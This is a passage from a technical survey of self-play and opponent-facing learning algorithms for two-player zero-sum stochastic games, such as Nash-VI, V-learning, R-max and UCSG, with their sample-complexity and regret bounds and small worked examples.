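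If each player solves its own matrix as a zero-sum game, the learner mixes evenly and the opponent always picks 2. The expected upper estimate is then 1/2. But a learner who knew the opponent's strategy would also pick 2 and win every time, so the upper estimate is too low. Xie and colleagues point out this problem and conclude that the players must coordinate their choices.

VI-ULCB coordinates them by looking for a pair of mixtures $(x,y)$ in which $x$ is the best reply to $y$ under the upper matrix and $y$ is the best reply to $x$ under the lower one:

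$$x^{\top}\overline Qy=\max_{x'}x'^{\top}\overline Qy,\qquad x^{\top}\underline Qy=\min_{y'}x^{\top}\underline Qy'.$$

In the example, every such pair has the learner pick 2 and the opponent pick 2 at least half of the time. The two players therefore try out the one pair of picks that they know nothing about. The upper estimate is also valid again. If $\overline Q_h$ is at least the best-response payoff for every pair of actions, then

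$$\overline V_h(s)=\max_{x'}x'^{\top}\overline Q_h(s)\,y\;\ge\;\max_{x'}x'^{\top}Q_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s)\,y=V_h^{\dagger,\nu}(s),$$

and the bonus carries the inequality back one more step.

The stage game is hard to solve because it is now general-sum. The two players have different payoff matrices, so one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium of such a game always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class PPAD, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known. Bai and Jin note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm usually finds an equilibrium quickly in practice, and that their proof tolerates a small error in the solution. Still, VI-ULCB must solve a stage game for every state and step in every episode, with no guarantee of doing so in reasonable time. Turn-based games avoid this problem because each stage matrix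 has a single row or column.

### Letting the players' moves be correlated

Xie and colleagues avoided the hard computation in their algorithm OMNI-VI by asking for less than a Nash equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution $\pi$ over pairs of actions, from which neither player gains on average by ignoring the draw and committing beforehand to one fixed action:

$$\sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\big[\overline Q(a',b)-\overline Q(a,b)\big]\le 0\;\text{ for every }a',\qquad \sum_{a,b}\pi(a,b)\big[\underline Q(a,b)-\underline Q(a,b')\big]\le 0\;\text{ for every }b'.$$

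The players' actions may be correlated, unlike in a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the definition, so a solution always exists. Bai and colleagues explain that the conditions are $A+B$ linear inequalities in the $AB$ unknown probabilities, so a linear program can find a solution in polynomial time.

The weaker notion is enough because the argument for $\overline V_h$ needs only these inequalities. In the first inequality, the payoff from switching to $a'$ depends on $\pi$ only through the opponent's marginal policy, the probability of each $b$ when we ignore $a$. The upper estimate is therefore at least the best-response payoff against that marginal, even though $\pi$ draws the two moves jointly. The learner's marginal has the symmetric guarantee, and the algorithm returns both marginals.

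If the upper and lower matrices are the same matrix, with value $v$, the marginals of $\pi$ are exactly a Nash equilibrium. The maximizing player's best reply to any mixture earns at least $v$, so the first inequality makes the expected payoff under $\pi$ at least $v$. The minimizing player's best reply to any mixture holds the payoff to at most $v$, so the second inequality makes the expected payoff at most $v$. Each player's best reply to the other's marginal therefore gives a payoff of exactly $v$, and neither player can gain by deviating.

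### From $H^4S^2AB$ to $H^3SAB$

The size of the bonus determines how many episodes these algorithms need. When we subtract the lower estimate from the upper one for some pair of actions, the payoff cancels and what remains is $2\beta$ plus the expected difference at the next state. Following the path of play to the end, $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ is roughly the sum of the bonuses that the players meet along the way. Suppose the bonus on the $n$-th visit is $b/\sqrt n$. One step of the game has at most $SAB$ combinations of state and actions, which share $K$ visits, so the bonuses at that step add up to at most $2b\sqrt{SABK}$. Over all $H$ steps,

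$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\overline V_1^k-\underline V_1^k\right)\;\lesssim\;bH\sqrt{SABK}.$$

In VI-ULCB, $b$ is of order $H\sqrt S$. Requiring the average over the $K$ episodes to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives Bai and Jin's bound of $\tilde O(H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes.

The bonus contains a factor of $\sqrt S$ because the algorithm computes its policies from the same data it uses to estimate the transitions. The estimates must cover the best-response payoffs, which depend on the current policies and therefore on that data. A bonus that protects against every possible set of next-state payoffs has to grow with $\sqrt S$. With a single decision-maker, the estimates need to cover only the payoff of an optimal policy, which does not depend on the data, so the extra factor is unnecessary.

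Liu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, removed the factor with an algorithm called Nash-VI. It computes a coarse correlated equilibrium at each state, and adds a second bonus

$$\gamma=\frac cH\,\widehat P_h\left(\overline V_{h+1}-\underline V_{h+1}\right).$$

The analysis splits the troublesome payoff into the equilibrium value and a remainder. The equilibrium value is fixed, so a bonus without $\sqrt S$ covers it. The remainder depends on the data, but it cannot exceed the current difference between the upper and lower estimates, and $\gamma$ covers it by adding a small fraction of that difference. This inflates the difference by a factor of about $1+c/H$ at each step, which compounds to a constant factor over $H$ steps. The main part of $b$ falls from $H\sqrt S$ to $H$, and the bound falls to $\tilde O(H^4SAB/\varepsilon^2)$.

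A sharper first bonus removes one factor of $H$. The standard bonus assumes that the payoff after each step could vary by as much as $H$. Liu and colleagues instead use a variance estimated from the data. The variances along one episode add up to the variance of the total payoff, which is at most $H^2$, while the worst-case variances over $H$ steps would add up to $H^3$. The algorithm then needs $\tilde O(H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes.

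That figure is accurate only when ε is small. The full bound also contains a term of order $H^3S^2AB/\varepsilon$, which is the larger of the two until ε falls below about $1/S$. With 1,000 states and ε = 0.1, this term is a hundred times larger than the leading term.

Nash-VI keeps the policies from the episode in which $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ was smallest and returns their marginals, one Markov policy for each player. Its total duality gap over $K$ episodes is $\tilde O(\sqrt{H^3SABK})$, so the policies it plays during learning also improve on average.

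### The joint table without a model

Nash-VI stores estimated transition probabilities, which takes memory proportional to $S^2ABH$. Nash Q-learning, in the optimistic version of Bai and colleagues, stores only the Q-values. After the $t$-th visit to a pair of actions it sets

$$\overline Q_h(s,a,b)\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)\,\overline Q_h(s,a,b)+\alpha_t\left(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\beta_t\right),\qquad \alpha_t=\frac{H+1}{H+t},$$

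where $s'$ is the next state that actually occurred. The lower estimate follows the same rule with the bonus subtracted, and the players again draw their moves from a coarse correlated equilibrium. The algorithm uses each sample once, on a next-state estimate that does not depend on that sample, and so avoids the extra factor of $S$ without a second bonus. Its cost is $\tilde O(H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes.

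*Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) matches Nash-VI's sample complexity with this approach. Its algorithm, ME-Nash-QL, needs $\tilde O(H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes (the paper counts steps, so it writes $H^4$), uses memory proportional to $SABH$, and returns Markov policies. It fixes a reference value early, then needs fresh data only to estimate the small difference between next-state values and that reference. Its bound holds after about $SABH^9$ episodes, while Nash-VI's holds after about $S^3ABH^3$, so ME-Nash-QL's takes effect sooner when $S$ exceeds $H^3$.

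All these bounds contain $AB$, which is unavoidable for some tasks. Liu and colleagues prove that an algorithm that explores without seeing payoffs, and learns them only afterwards, needs a number of episodes proportional to $AB$ in the worst case. To do better, an algorithm must use the payoffs to choose which actions to try.

### One table per player

Nash V-learning, also by Bai and colleagues, does this with an adversarial bandit at every state and step. In this problem, a player chooses one of $A$ actions in each round and suffers a loss that depends on the action. The losses can change arbitrarily between rounds, and an adversary may choose them based on the player's past actions. The player sees only the loss of the action it chose. Even so, some algorithms have a total loss over $t$ rounds that exceeds that of the best single action by only about $\sqrt{At}$.

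The learner treats each visit to state $s$ at step $h$ as one round of a bandit problem. An action's loss depends on the opponent's move and the next state, but the bandit guarantee holds however the losses are generated, so it does not depend on the number of opponent actions $B$.

The learner keeps an upper estimate $\overline V_h(s)$, which starts at $H$, and a running loss $L_h(s,a)$ for each of its own actions, which starts at 0. Suppose it visits $s$ for the $t$-th time, plays $a$, receives $r$ and moves to $s'$. It then makes four updates:

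1. The value: $\overline V_h(s)\leftarrow\min\{H,\;(1-\alpha_t)\overline V_h(s)+\alpha_t(r+\overline V_{h+1}(s')+\overline\beta_t)\}$.
2. A loss estimate for the action played, $\hat\ell(a)=\dfrac{H-r-\overline V_{h+1}(s')}{\mu_h(a\mid s)+\eta_t}$, and 0 for every other action.
3. The running loss of every action $a'$: $L_h(s,a')\leftarrow(1-\alpha_t)L_h(s,a')+\alpha_t\hat\ell(a')$.
4. The policy: $\mu_h(a'\mid s)$ becomes proportional to $\exp\!\left(-\frac{\eta_t}{\alpha_t}L_h(s,a')\right)$.

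The learning rate $\alpha_t$ is the same as in Nash Q-learning, $\eta_t$ is $\sqrt{\log A/(At)}$, and the bonus $\overline\beta_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{H^4A/t}$. The opponent runs the symmetric algorithm, in which it keeps a lower estimate $\underline V_h(s)$ that starts at 0, subtracts a bonus, and uses $r+\underline V_{h+1}(s')$ as its loss.

The learning rate gives more weight to recent visits. With $H=10$, the tenth visit gets a weight of 11/20, compared with 1/10 in a plain average. Early results deserve less weight because they relied on next-step estimates that were still too high. Dividing by $\mu_h(a\mid s)$ in the second update makes up for the actions whose losses the learner did not see, so an action that it plays a tenth of the time gets entries about ten times larger. The added $\eta_t$ keeps the entry from becoming extremely large when the probability is tiny.

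On the first visit to X in the two-step game, the learner mixes evenly. If it picks 1 and wins, the loss is $2-1-0=1$. With $\eta_1\approx0.59$, the loss estimate for pick 1 is then about 0.92, and the probability of picking 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.37. After a defeat it would fall to about 0.25. The probability falls in both cases because pick 2 still has an estimated loss of 0, so the rule shifts towards the untried action.

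### Replaying the stored history

The policies in use after the last episode carry no guarantee. The estimate $\overline V_h(s)$ summarises visits under many different policies, and the latest one may be a poor one. To find a policy that does carry a guarantee, write out what the value update has accumulated by episode $k$. If $s$ occurred at step $h$ in the earlier episodes $k_1,\dots,k_t$, then, leaving aside the cap at $H$,

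$$\overline V_h^k(s)=\alpha_t^0H+\sum_{i=1}^{t}\alpha_t^i\left[r^{k_i}+\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}(s'^{\,k_i})+\overline\beta_i\right],\qquad \alpha_t^i=\alpha_i\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}(1-\alpha_j).$$

Once there has been a visit, $\alpha_t^0=0$ and the other weights add up to 1. The estimate is therefore a weighted average of what happened in past episodes, each followed by the next-step estimate as it stood in that episode. Bai and colleagues define a policy that plays out this average. It works as follows:

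1. Before the game, draw an episode $k$ uniformly from the $K$ that the algorithm played.
2. In state $s$ at step $h$, list the episodes before $k$ in which $s$ occurred at that step, and draw the $i$-th of them with probability $\alpha_t^i$.
3. Replace $k$ with the episode drawn, and choose an action from the mixture that the player used in $s$ in that episode.
4. Go on to the next step with the new $k$.

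The result is called a certified policy. It is a general policy because the index $k$ acts as a memory that links the steps, which preserves the correlations that state-by-state averaging loses. The drawback is that the player must store every mixture it used in every episode.

The learner's table certifies the opponent's policy, and the opponent's table certifies the learner's. Write $\hat\mu_h^k$ and $\hat\nu_h^k$ for the replay procedure when it starts at step $h$ with index $k$. With high probability,

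$$\overline V_h^k(s)\ge V_h^{\dagger,\hat\nu_h^k}(s),\qquad \underline V_h^k(s)\le V_h^{\hat\mu_h^k,\dagger}(s).$$

The first inequality follows by induction backwards from the last step. At $s$, the weighted regret of the learner's bandit algorithm against the best fixed action is at most the bonuses. So $\overline V_h^k(s)$ is at least what the best fixed action would have earned against the mixtures the opponent used on those visits, with the future valued at $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}$. By the induction hypothesis, $\overline V_{h+1}^{k_i}$ is at least the best-response payoff against $\hat\nu_{h+1}^{k_i}$. The certified policy uses the same mixtures with the same weights and then continues with $\hat\nu_{h+1}^{k_i}$, so no policy can earn more than $\overline V_h^k(s)$ against it.

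### Why the cost grows with $A+B$

It remains to show that the gap between the upper and lower estimates shrinks. Both players update on the same episodes with the same learning rate, so their two weighted averages contain the same payoffs and the same next states. The payoffs cancel on subtraction, and the difference at $s$ is a weighted average of earlier differences at the next step, plus the two players' bonuses. This cancellation relies on the symmetry between the players. With only one player's table, the expression would still contain the realised payoffs, which depend on the other player's actions.

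The combined bonus after $n$ visits to a state is of order $\sqrt{H^4(A+B)/n}$, and $n$ now counts visits to the state, not to a pair of actions in it. The same sum as before, with $S$ entries per step in place of $SAB$, gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\overline V_1^k-\underline V_1^k\right)\;\lesssim\;H\cdot\sqrt{H^4(A+B)}\cdot\sqrt{SK}=\sqrt{H^6S(A+B)K},$$

and so $\tilde O(H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes are enough. No step of the argument requires an accurate payoff for any particular pair $(a,b)$. The algorithm only has to know how each player's own actions fare against the mixtures that the other player actually uses. With 100 actions each, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200.

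Jin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *V-Learning*, reduced the required number of episodes to $\tilde O(H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2)$, or $H^5S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ up to a factor of two. Their bandit algorithm has a tighter guarantee for regret weighted by $\alpha_t^i$, so the bonus shrinks from order $\sqrt{H^4A/t}$ to $\sqrt{H^3A/t}$. They also show that any adversarial bandit algorithm with a suitable guarantee for weighted regret can be used in its place.

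Jin and colleagues also avoid the storage problem with a variant called monotonic V-learning, in which the upper estimate can only decrease and the lower one can only increase. Each player returns, at every state, the weighted average of the mixtures it used there, which is an ordinary Markov policy. The monotone estimates make this averaging valid. Every earlier next-step upper estimate in the weighted sum is at least as large as the final one, so replacing them all with the final one still gives a valid upper bound. The matrix at the state is then fixed, so payoffs are linear in the mixture. The players must exchange a little information at the end, because the right weights for one player depend on when the other player's estimate last changed.

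### What an uncooperative opponent would break

The joint-table algorithms also need the opponent's cooperation to reach unexplored parts of the game. In Nash-VI, the difference $\overline V_h(s)-\underline V_h(s)$ is an average over the distribution $\pi$ from which both players draw their moves. If the difference is large, the players are likely to play poorly estimated action pairs during the episode, which makes those estimates more accurate.

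Suppose again that the pair (2,2) is untried at state X, but that an outside opponent always picks 1 there. Under the coarse correlated equilibrium, the learner still picks 2, because the equilibrium is computed on the assumption that the opponent will pick 2 at least half the time and so test the pair. The pair never occurs, so the estimates never change, and the learner loses at X in every episode although it could secure an average of 1/2. A learner facing an arbitrary opponent must therefore choose its policy differently.

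VI-Explore, Bai and Jin's explore-first algorithm, relies on control of both players even more directly. For each state $s$, it defines a payoff of 1 for reaching $s$ and 0 for everything else. It then treats each pair of moves as one action of a single agent with $AB$ actions, and runs a one-player algorithm to find the joint policy that reaches $s$ most often. It plays that policy repeatedly to collect data on $s$. After doing this for every state, VI-Explore solves the estimated game backwards, with a zero-sum matrix game at each state, which avoids the hard general-sum problem. The algorithm needs $\tilde O(H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2)$ episodes.

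### Checking the output

For a pair of Markov policies in a known game, we can compute the duality gap exactly. Freeze the learner's policy $\mu$ and work backwards, letting the opponent choose its best action at each state:

$$V_h^{\mu,\dagger}(s)=\min_{b}\sum_a\mu_h(a\mid s)\Big[r_h(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V_{h+1}^{\mu,\dagger}(s')\Big].$$

The same recursion with the roles exchanged gives $V^{\dagger,\nu}$, and the difference between the two values at the start is the gap. Suppose an algorithm for the two-step game returns an exact equilibrium policy for the opponent and a learner policy that picks 1 at the start with probability 0.6, mixes evenly at X and picks 1 at Y. The most anyone can earn against this opponent is 0.25. An opponent who knows the learner's policy picks 2 at the start, which leads to X only 40% of the time, and holds the learner to 0.2. The gap is 0.05, all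 due to the learner's first move.

When the transitions are unknown, the difference $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$ serves as a certificate, valid with high probability if the bonuses are large enough. An independent test is to freeze one policy and train an ordinary one-player algorithm against it, since a fixed Markov opponent can be treated as part of the environment. Finding a strategy that beats the frozen policy proves that the policy has a weakness, but failing to find one may only mean that the training was too short.

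The test may be infeasible for certified policies, which are not Markov. Bai and colleagues prove that finding an approximate best response to an arbitrary general policy by playing against it is at least as hard as learning parity with noise, a problem whose presumed difficulty underlies some cryptographic schemes. In their construction, the opponent plays a random string of bits. With its last move, it indicates whether the number of ones in a hidden set of positions is odd or even, but this signal is sometimes false. The learner chooses which positions the game's state tracks and wins if the parity of the bits in those positions matches the signal. Its best response is to track exactly the hidden set, so a fast method for finding best responses would also find the set. This is a worst-case result and does not show that any particular certified policy is hard to attack. But if learning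 parity with noise is as hard as presumed, no efficient test works for every general policy, which is a practical reason to prefer algorithms that return Markov policies.

### The best bounds so far

| Algorithm | Table | Episodes for a gap of ε, up to logarithms | Policies returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VI-ULCB | Joint | $H^4S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | Markov |
| VI-Explore | Joint | $H^5S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ | Markov |
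| Nash Q-learning | Joint | $H^5SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Certified |
| Nash-VI | Joint | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Markov |
| ME-Nash-QL | Joint | $H^3SAB/\varepsilon^2$ | Markov |
| Nash V-learning, 2020 version | Separate | $H^6S(A+B)/\varepsilon^2$ | Certified |
| V-learning, 2021 version | Separate | $H^5S\max(A,B)/\varepsilon^2$ | Certified, or Markov in the monotonic variant |

The bounds in the table are leading terms for small ε. Ignoring constants, Nash-VI and ME-Nash-QL need fewer episodes than V-learning when the smaller of $A$ and $B$ is below $H^2$. In a game of ten steps, the two approaches need the same number of episodes when each player has 100 actions. Li and colleagues give Go, with 360 actions and at least 150 steps, as a case that favours the joint table. This is a weak example because Go is turn-based. Only one player has a real choice at each step, so there are only as many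 action pairs as that player has actions, and the distinction between $AB$ and $A+B$ disappears. They also count $2^{361}$ states in Go, far too many for any table.

No algorithm that learns by playing appears to combine $H^3$ with $A+B$, although no known lower bound rules it out. In November 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) still described V-learning's dependence on $H$ as suboptimal in this setting. Jin and colleagues attribute one of V-learning's two extra factors of $H$ to its gradual updates and their learning rate, and suggest that variance-based bonuses like those of Nash-VI might remove the other.

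Chen and colleagues report that an algorithm called Q-FTRL is optimal in all the quantities at once, apart from logarithmic factors, when a simulator can return a sample of the next state for any state and pair of actions. The simulator removes the need to steer play towards unexplored states, so it remains open whether two players who must explore the game themselves can find an equilibrium with as few samples.

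## An arbitrary opponent whose moves are visible

A learner who controls only one player gets data only on the pairs of actions that the opponent lets occur. Because the opponent's moves are visible, the learner can record each observation under the pair of actions that produced it. It needs accurate estimates only for the pairs that occur, because a wrong estimate for any other pair does not add to its regret. All the algorithms below aim for low Nash-value regret. Low external regret is much harder to achieve and can take exponentially many episodes even with visible moves.

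### R-max

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) explain in *R-max* that exploring first and using the knowledge later can fail, because the opponent may choose its actions during exploration so that nothing new happens. The learner then earns little and learns nothing. Their algorithm, also called R-max, has no separate exploration stage.

The game runs without restarts, and the learner sees the opponent's action and the payoff after every step. Call a state together with a pair of actions an entry. R-max keeps a fictitious version of the game in which every entry starts as "unknown". An unknown entry pays the highest possible payoff, 1, and leads to an imaginary state that pays 1 forever. The algorithm repeats three steps:

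1. Compute the policy with the best worst case over the next $L$ steps of the fictitious game.
2. Follow this policy for $L$ steps, or until an entry becomes known.
3. Record each payoff and next state under the entry that occurred. After a fixed number of visits, mark the entry as known and replace its fictitious transitions with the observed frequencies.

To see why this works, let $p$ be the probability that play reaches an unknown entry during the $L$ steps, given whatever the opponent does. The real and fictitious games differ only on paths that reach such an entry. Average payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so, apart from small errors in the known entries,

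$$\text{real average payoff}\;\ge\;\text{fictitious average payoff}-p\;\ge\;\text{best guarantee in the real game}-p.$$

The second inequality holds because payoffs in the fictitious game are at least as high as in the real one everywhere. If the opponent keeps play on familiar entries, $p$ is small, and the learner earns about as much as it could guarantee with full knowledge. If $p$ is large, the learner gains data. This can happen only a limited number of times, because there are $SAB$ entries and each needs a fixed number of visits. The learner cannot predict which case will occur and does not need to.

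Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that, with high probability, the learner's average payoff comes within $2\varepsilon$ of the benchmark after a number of steps that is polynomial in $S$, the number of actions, $L$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The benchmark is the best guarantee among policies that, whatever the opponent does, need at most $L$ steps to come within $\varepsilon$ of their long-run average payoff. The number of steps can still be very large, because the proof requires at least $(4SL/\varepsilon)^3$ visits to an entry before it counts as known. With 10 states, $L=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $6.4\times10^{13}$ visits to each entry.

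Some entries may stay unknown forever. With a single decision-maker, an algorithm can sometimes tell that its model is good enough by checking that it has little chance of reaching the unknown entries. This is harder in a game, because the chance of reaching them depends on what the opponent does next.

### Traps, diameter and bias

R-max measures a policy by what it guarantees from the worst starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz defend this choice by arguing that a learner without prior knowledge cannot guess the right action in a state it may never see again. But the benchmark can be worthless in a game with a trap.

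Suppose a game has a good room, which pays the learner 1 per step, and a bad room, which pays 0. The game stays in the good room if the learner picks action 1 and moves to the bad room if the learner picks action 2. Once in the bad room, it stays there whenever the opponent picks action 2. A learner who knows these rules can stay in the good room and earn 1 per step forever. A learner who does not know them has to try action 2 to find out what it does, and after a single try the opponent can keep the game in the bad room forever. R-max's benchmark in this game is 0.

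Wei and colleagues rule out traps by assuming a finite diameter $D$. For two stationary policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, which depend only on the current state, let $T^{\mu,\nu}_{s\to s'}$ be the average number of steps that play takes to get from $s$ to $s'$. The finite-diameter assumption is

$$\max_{s,s'}\;\max_{\nu}\;\min_{\mu}\;T^{\mu,\nu}_{s\to s'}\le D,$$

so that against every stationary opponent the learner has some way to reach any state in $D$ steps on average. A stronger assumption, ergodicity, replaces the minimum over $\mu$ with a maximum. Play must then reach every state within $D$ steps on average even if neither player tries to get there.

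Suppose instead that, in both rooms, equal picks move the game to the other room and different picks leave it where it is. The learner can move the game with probability at least 1/2 at each step by picking whatever the opponent picks more often, so the diameter is 2. Ergodicity fails because the game never moves if the learner always picks 1 and the opponent always picks 2. If the game also changed rooms at random with probability 0.1 at every step, whatever the picks, ergodicity would hold with $D=10$.

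A game without a last step has no place to start solving backwards. Under the finite-diameter assumption, it still has a value per step $\rho^{\star}$, the same from every starting state, and a bias $v(s)$ for each state, which satisfy

$$\rho^{\star}+v(s)=\max_x\min_y\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The bias measures how much more the learner earns in total by starting in one state rather than another. In the game with the new rules, let the bad room have bias 0 and the good room bias $w$. The bad room is matching pennies with a prize of $w$, so $\rho^{\star}=w/2$. In the good room, the learner receives 1 and wants the picks to differ, so $\rho^{\star}+w=1+w/2$. These two equations give $w=1$ and $\rho^{\star}=1/2$.

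The bias span is the difference between the largest and the smallest bias, which is 1 in this game. It never exceeds the diameter $D$, because a learner in a poor state can reach the best one in $D$ steps on average and gives up at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. The span determines how much reward the learner can lose from a wrong estimate of the transitions.

### UCSG

Wei and colleagues measure regret over $T$ steps as $\sum_t(\rho^{\star}-r_t)$, where $r_t$ is the payoff at step $t$. Their algorithm, UCSG (Upper Confidence Stochastic Game), divides the $T$ steps into phases and keeps the learner's policy fixed within each phase. A phase runs as follows:

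1. Estimate the transition probabilities of every entry from the counts of all earlier phases.
2. Build a confidence set around each estimate. After $n$ visits, the set contains the probabilities whose total absolute difference from the estimate is at most about $\sqrt{S/n}$, apart from logarithms, and that also pass a second test based on the variance. With high probability, the true game lies in these sets in every phase.
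3. Choose the game in the sets, and the policy in that game, that together give the highest worst-case payoff per step, up to an error of $1/\sqrt t$ in a phase that starts at step $t$.
4. Play the policy until some entry has occurred as often in this phase as in all earlier ones together.

Wei and colleagues reduce the third step, a search over infinitely many games, to solving a single extended game. In this game, the learner chooses an ordinary action and, for each possible reply by the opponent, transition probabilities from the confidence set. The opponent's moves stay the same. A version of value iteration solves the extended game, and the solution gives both the optimistic model and the policy.

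The stopping rule keeps the number of phases small. Each phase doubles the count of some entry, which can happen only about $\log_2T$ times per entry. The two-room game has 8 entries, so a million steps contain at most about 160 phases.

Wei and colleagues write $A$ for the number of action pairs, which is $AB$ when each player's actions have their own symbol. With high probability, the regret of UCSG is at most

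$$\tilde O\big(D^3S^5AB+DS\sqrt{ABT}\big)\ \text{under ergodicity},\qquad \tilde O\big((DS^2ABT^2)^{1/3}\big)\ \text{under finite diameter}.$$

Even a single decision-maker faces a regret lower bound of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$, so the $\sqrt T$ growth is the best possible. However, the bound also has a large constant term, $D^3S^5AB$. When ergodicity holds, both bounds apply, but with $S=D=10$ and two actions per player, the $\sqrt T$ bound becomes the smaller one only after more than a hundred billion steps, ignoring constant factors and logarithms.

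Wei and colleagues restate R-max's guarantee in their own terms to compare it with UCSG's. To bring the average shortfall per step down to $\varepsilon$, R-max needs about $D^3S^2AB/\varepsilon^6$ steps and UCSG about $DS^2AB/\varepsilon^3$. With $D=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, UCSG's number is 100,000 times smaller. UCSG also does not need to know in advance how quickly good policies reach their long-run average.

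### Replacing a changing opponent with a fixed one

The analysis of one-player algorithms compares long-run averages under fixed policies, but an arbitrary opponent need not have one. For each phase $k$, Wei and colleagues construct an imaginary opponent $\bar\nu_k$ with a fixed policy after the fact. In state $s$, $\bar\nu_k$ plays each action with the average probability that the real opponent gave it over the phase's visits to $s$. This average is undefined in states the phase never visits, but they show that phases with unvisited states take up few steps in total.

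The regret of a phase then splits into four differences per step:

1. The value of the true game minus the worst-case payoff of the learner's policy in the optimistic model. Optimism makes this at most the planning error of $1/\sqrt t$.
2. That worst-case payoff minus the payoff against $\bar\nu_k$ in the same model. This is never positive, because no opponent can do better than the worst case.
3. The payoff against $\bar\nu_k$ in the optimistic model minus the payoff against $\bar\nu_k$ in the true game.
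4. The long-run payoff against $\bar\nu_k$ in the true game minus what the learner actually received. This is small because $\bar\nu_k$ reproduces how often each entry occurred.

The third difference is the hard one. It is roughly the error in the transition probabilities multiplied by the bias span of the two policies actually in play, not the span of the equilibrium. With a single decision-maker, that span is at most $D$, because an optimal policy would otherwise travel to the better states. In a game, this argument can fail because $\bar\nu_k$ need not be the worst case for the learner's policy. In the two-room game, if the learner always picks 1 and the opponent always picks 2, play that starts in the good room stays there, and the advantage of starting there grows without limit.

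Ergodicity solves this because every pair of policies then reaches every state within $D$ steps on average in the true game, and within $2D$ steps on average in any model close enough to it. The term $D^3S^5AB$ comes from the phases in which the model is not yet close enough or play is atypical.

Assuming only finite diameter, Wei and colleagues instead divide the $T$ steps, for the analysis only, into stretches of $L$ steps and treat each as an episode. Ignoring what happens after each stretch adds about $TD/L$ to the total regret, and estimation errors add about $S\sqrt{LABT}$. Setting $L=(D^2T/(S^2AB))^{1/3}$ makes these terms equal and gives the $T^{2/3}$ bound.

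### Sampling a game from the learner's beliefs

Posterior sampling is an alternative to optimism that avoids confidence sets. The learner starts with a prior distribution over possible games and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed transition. From time to time, it draws one game at random from the current distribution and plays that game's equilibrium policy.

The random draw produces exploration without a bonus. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform belief about the probability that one pair of picks leads to the good room, and the pair leads there in 3 of 4 visits. Its belief then has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.18, so one draw may be 0.5 and the next 0.85. After 300 successes in 400 visits, the standard deviation is 0.02 and all draws are near 0.75. Entries with little data therefore look attractive in some draws, and the learner then plays policies that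 test them if the opponent allows it.

Jafarnia Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2024), in *A Bayesian Learning Algorithm for Unknown Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, apply this to games without restarts. Their algorithm, PSRL-ZSG, draws a new game when the count of some entry has doubled, or when the current phase has become longer than the previous one by more than a step. Let $W$ be an upper bound on the bias span of every game that the prior allows (the paper calls it $H$). The Bayesian regret, which is the expected regret when the true game comes from the prior, is then

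$$\tilde O\big(WS\sqrt{ABT}\big),$$

and this requires only finite diameter, where UCSG has $T^{2/3}$.

The improvement comes from avoiding the imaginary opponent. Given the history, the true game and the sampled game have the same distribution at the start of each phase. The value $\rho_k$ of the sampled game therefore matches $\rho^{\star}$ on average, and the proof needs no optimism. Let $x$ be the equilibrium mixture of the sampled game at state $s$. For any mixture $y$ that the opponent may use there,

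$$\rho_k+v_k(s)\;\le\;\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\Big[r(s,a,b)+\sum_{s'}P_k(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v_k(s')\Big].$$

This holds at each step separately, so the opponent may change $y$ as often as it likes. If we subtract the payoff from both sides and sum the inequalities over a phase, the bias of each next state on the right cancels against the bias of the state where the following step starts. This leaves at most $W$ per phase, plus $W$ times the differences between the sampled and true transition probabilities. Because $v_k$ is the bias of the sampled game's equilibrium, its span is at most $W$ however the opponent plays. UCSG's analysis had no such limit because it used the bias of the policies being played.

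The constants are large here too. With $W=1$, the explicit bound for the two-room game stays above the trivial bound of $T/2$ for about the first million steps. Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues ran no experiments, and remark that meaningful ones are hard to design when the opponent can do anything.

### What Bayesian regret leaves open

A worst-case bound, like that of UCSG, holds for every game that satisfies the assumptions. Bayesian regret is an average over games, so it can be small even if regret is large in unlikely games. If the average is 1,000, games with a total prior probability of 1% could have a regret of 100,000 each while the others have none. Regret against the value of the game can also be negative when the opponent plays badly, which can offset positive regret in games where the learner plays badly. The proof also does not cover a learner whose prior differs from the distribution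 that produced the game.

Jafarnia Jahromi and colleagues also restrict the opponent, whose actions may depend in any way on the history but not on the true game. Without this restriction, an opponent who knows the transition probabilities could pick action 2 only in games where a certain transition is likely. Its actions would then be evidence about the game, which the learner would ignore because its update uses only the observed transitions. The proof relies on the sampled and true games having the same distribution given the history, and this would no longer hold.

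*Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* extends the method to episodes. The learner draws one game before each episode and plays that game's equilibrium policy until the episode ends. Because the game restarts each episode, the analysis does not need a bound on the diameter. The payoffs, which lie between −1 and 1, may also be unknown. The expected regret is of order $HS\sqrt{ABHK}$ up to a logarithmic factor, where $S$ is the total number of states in the game. This result assumes that the transition probabilities are the same at every step.

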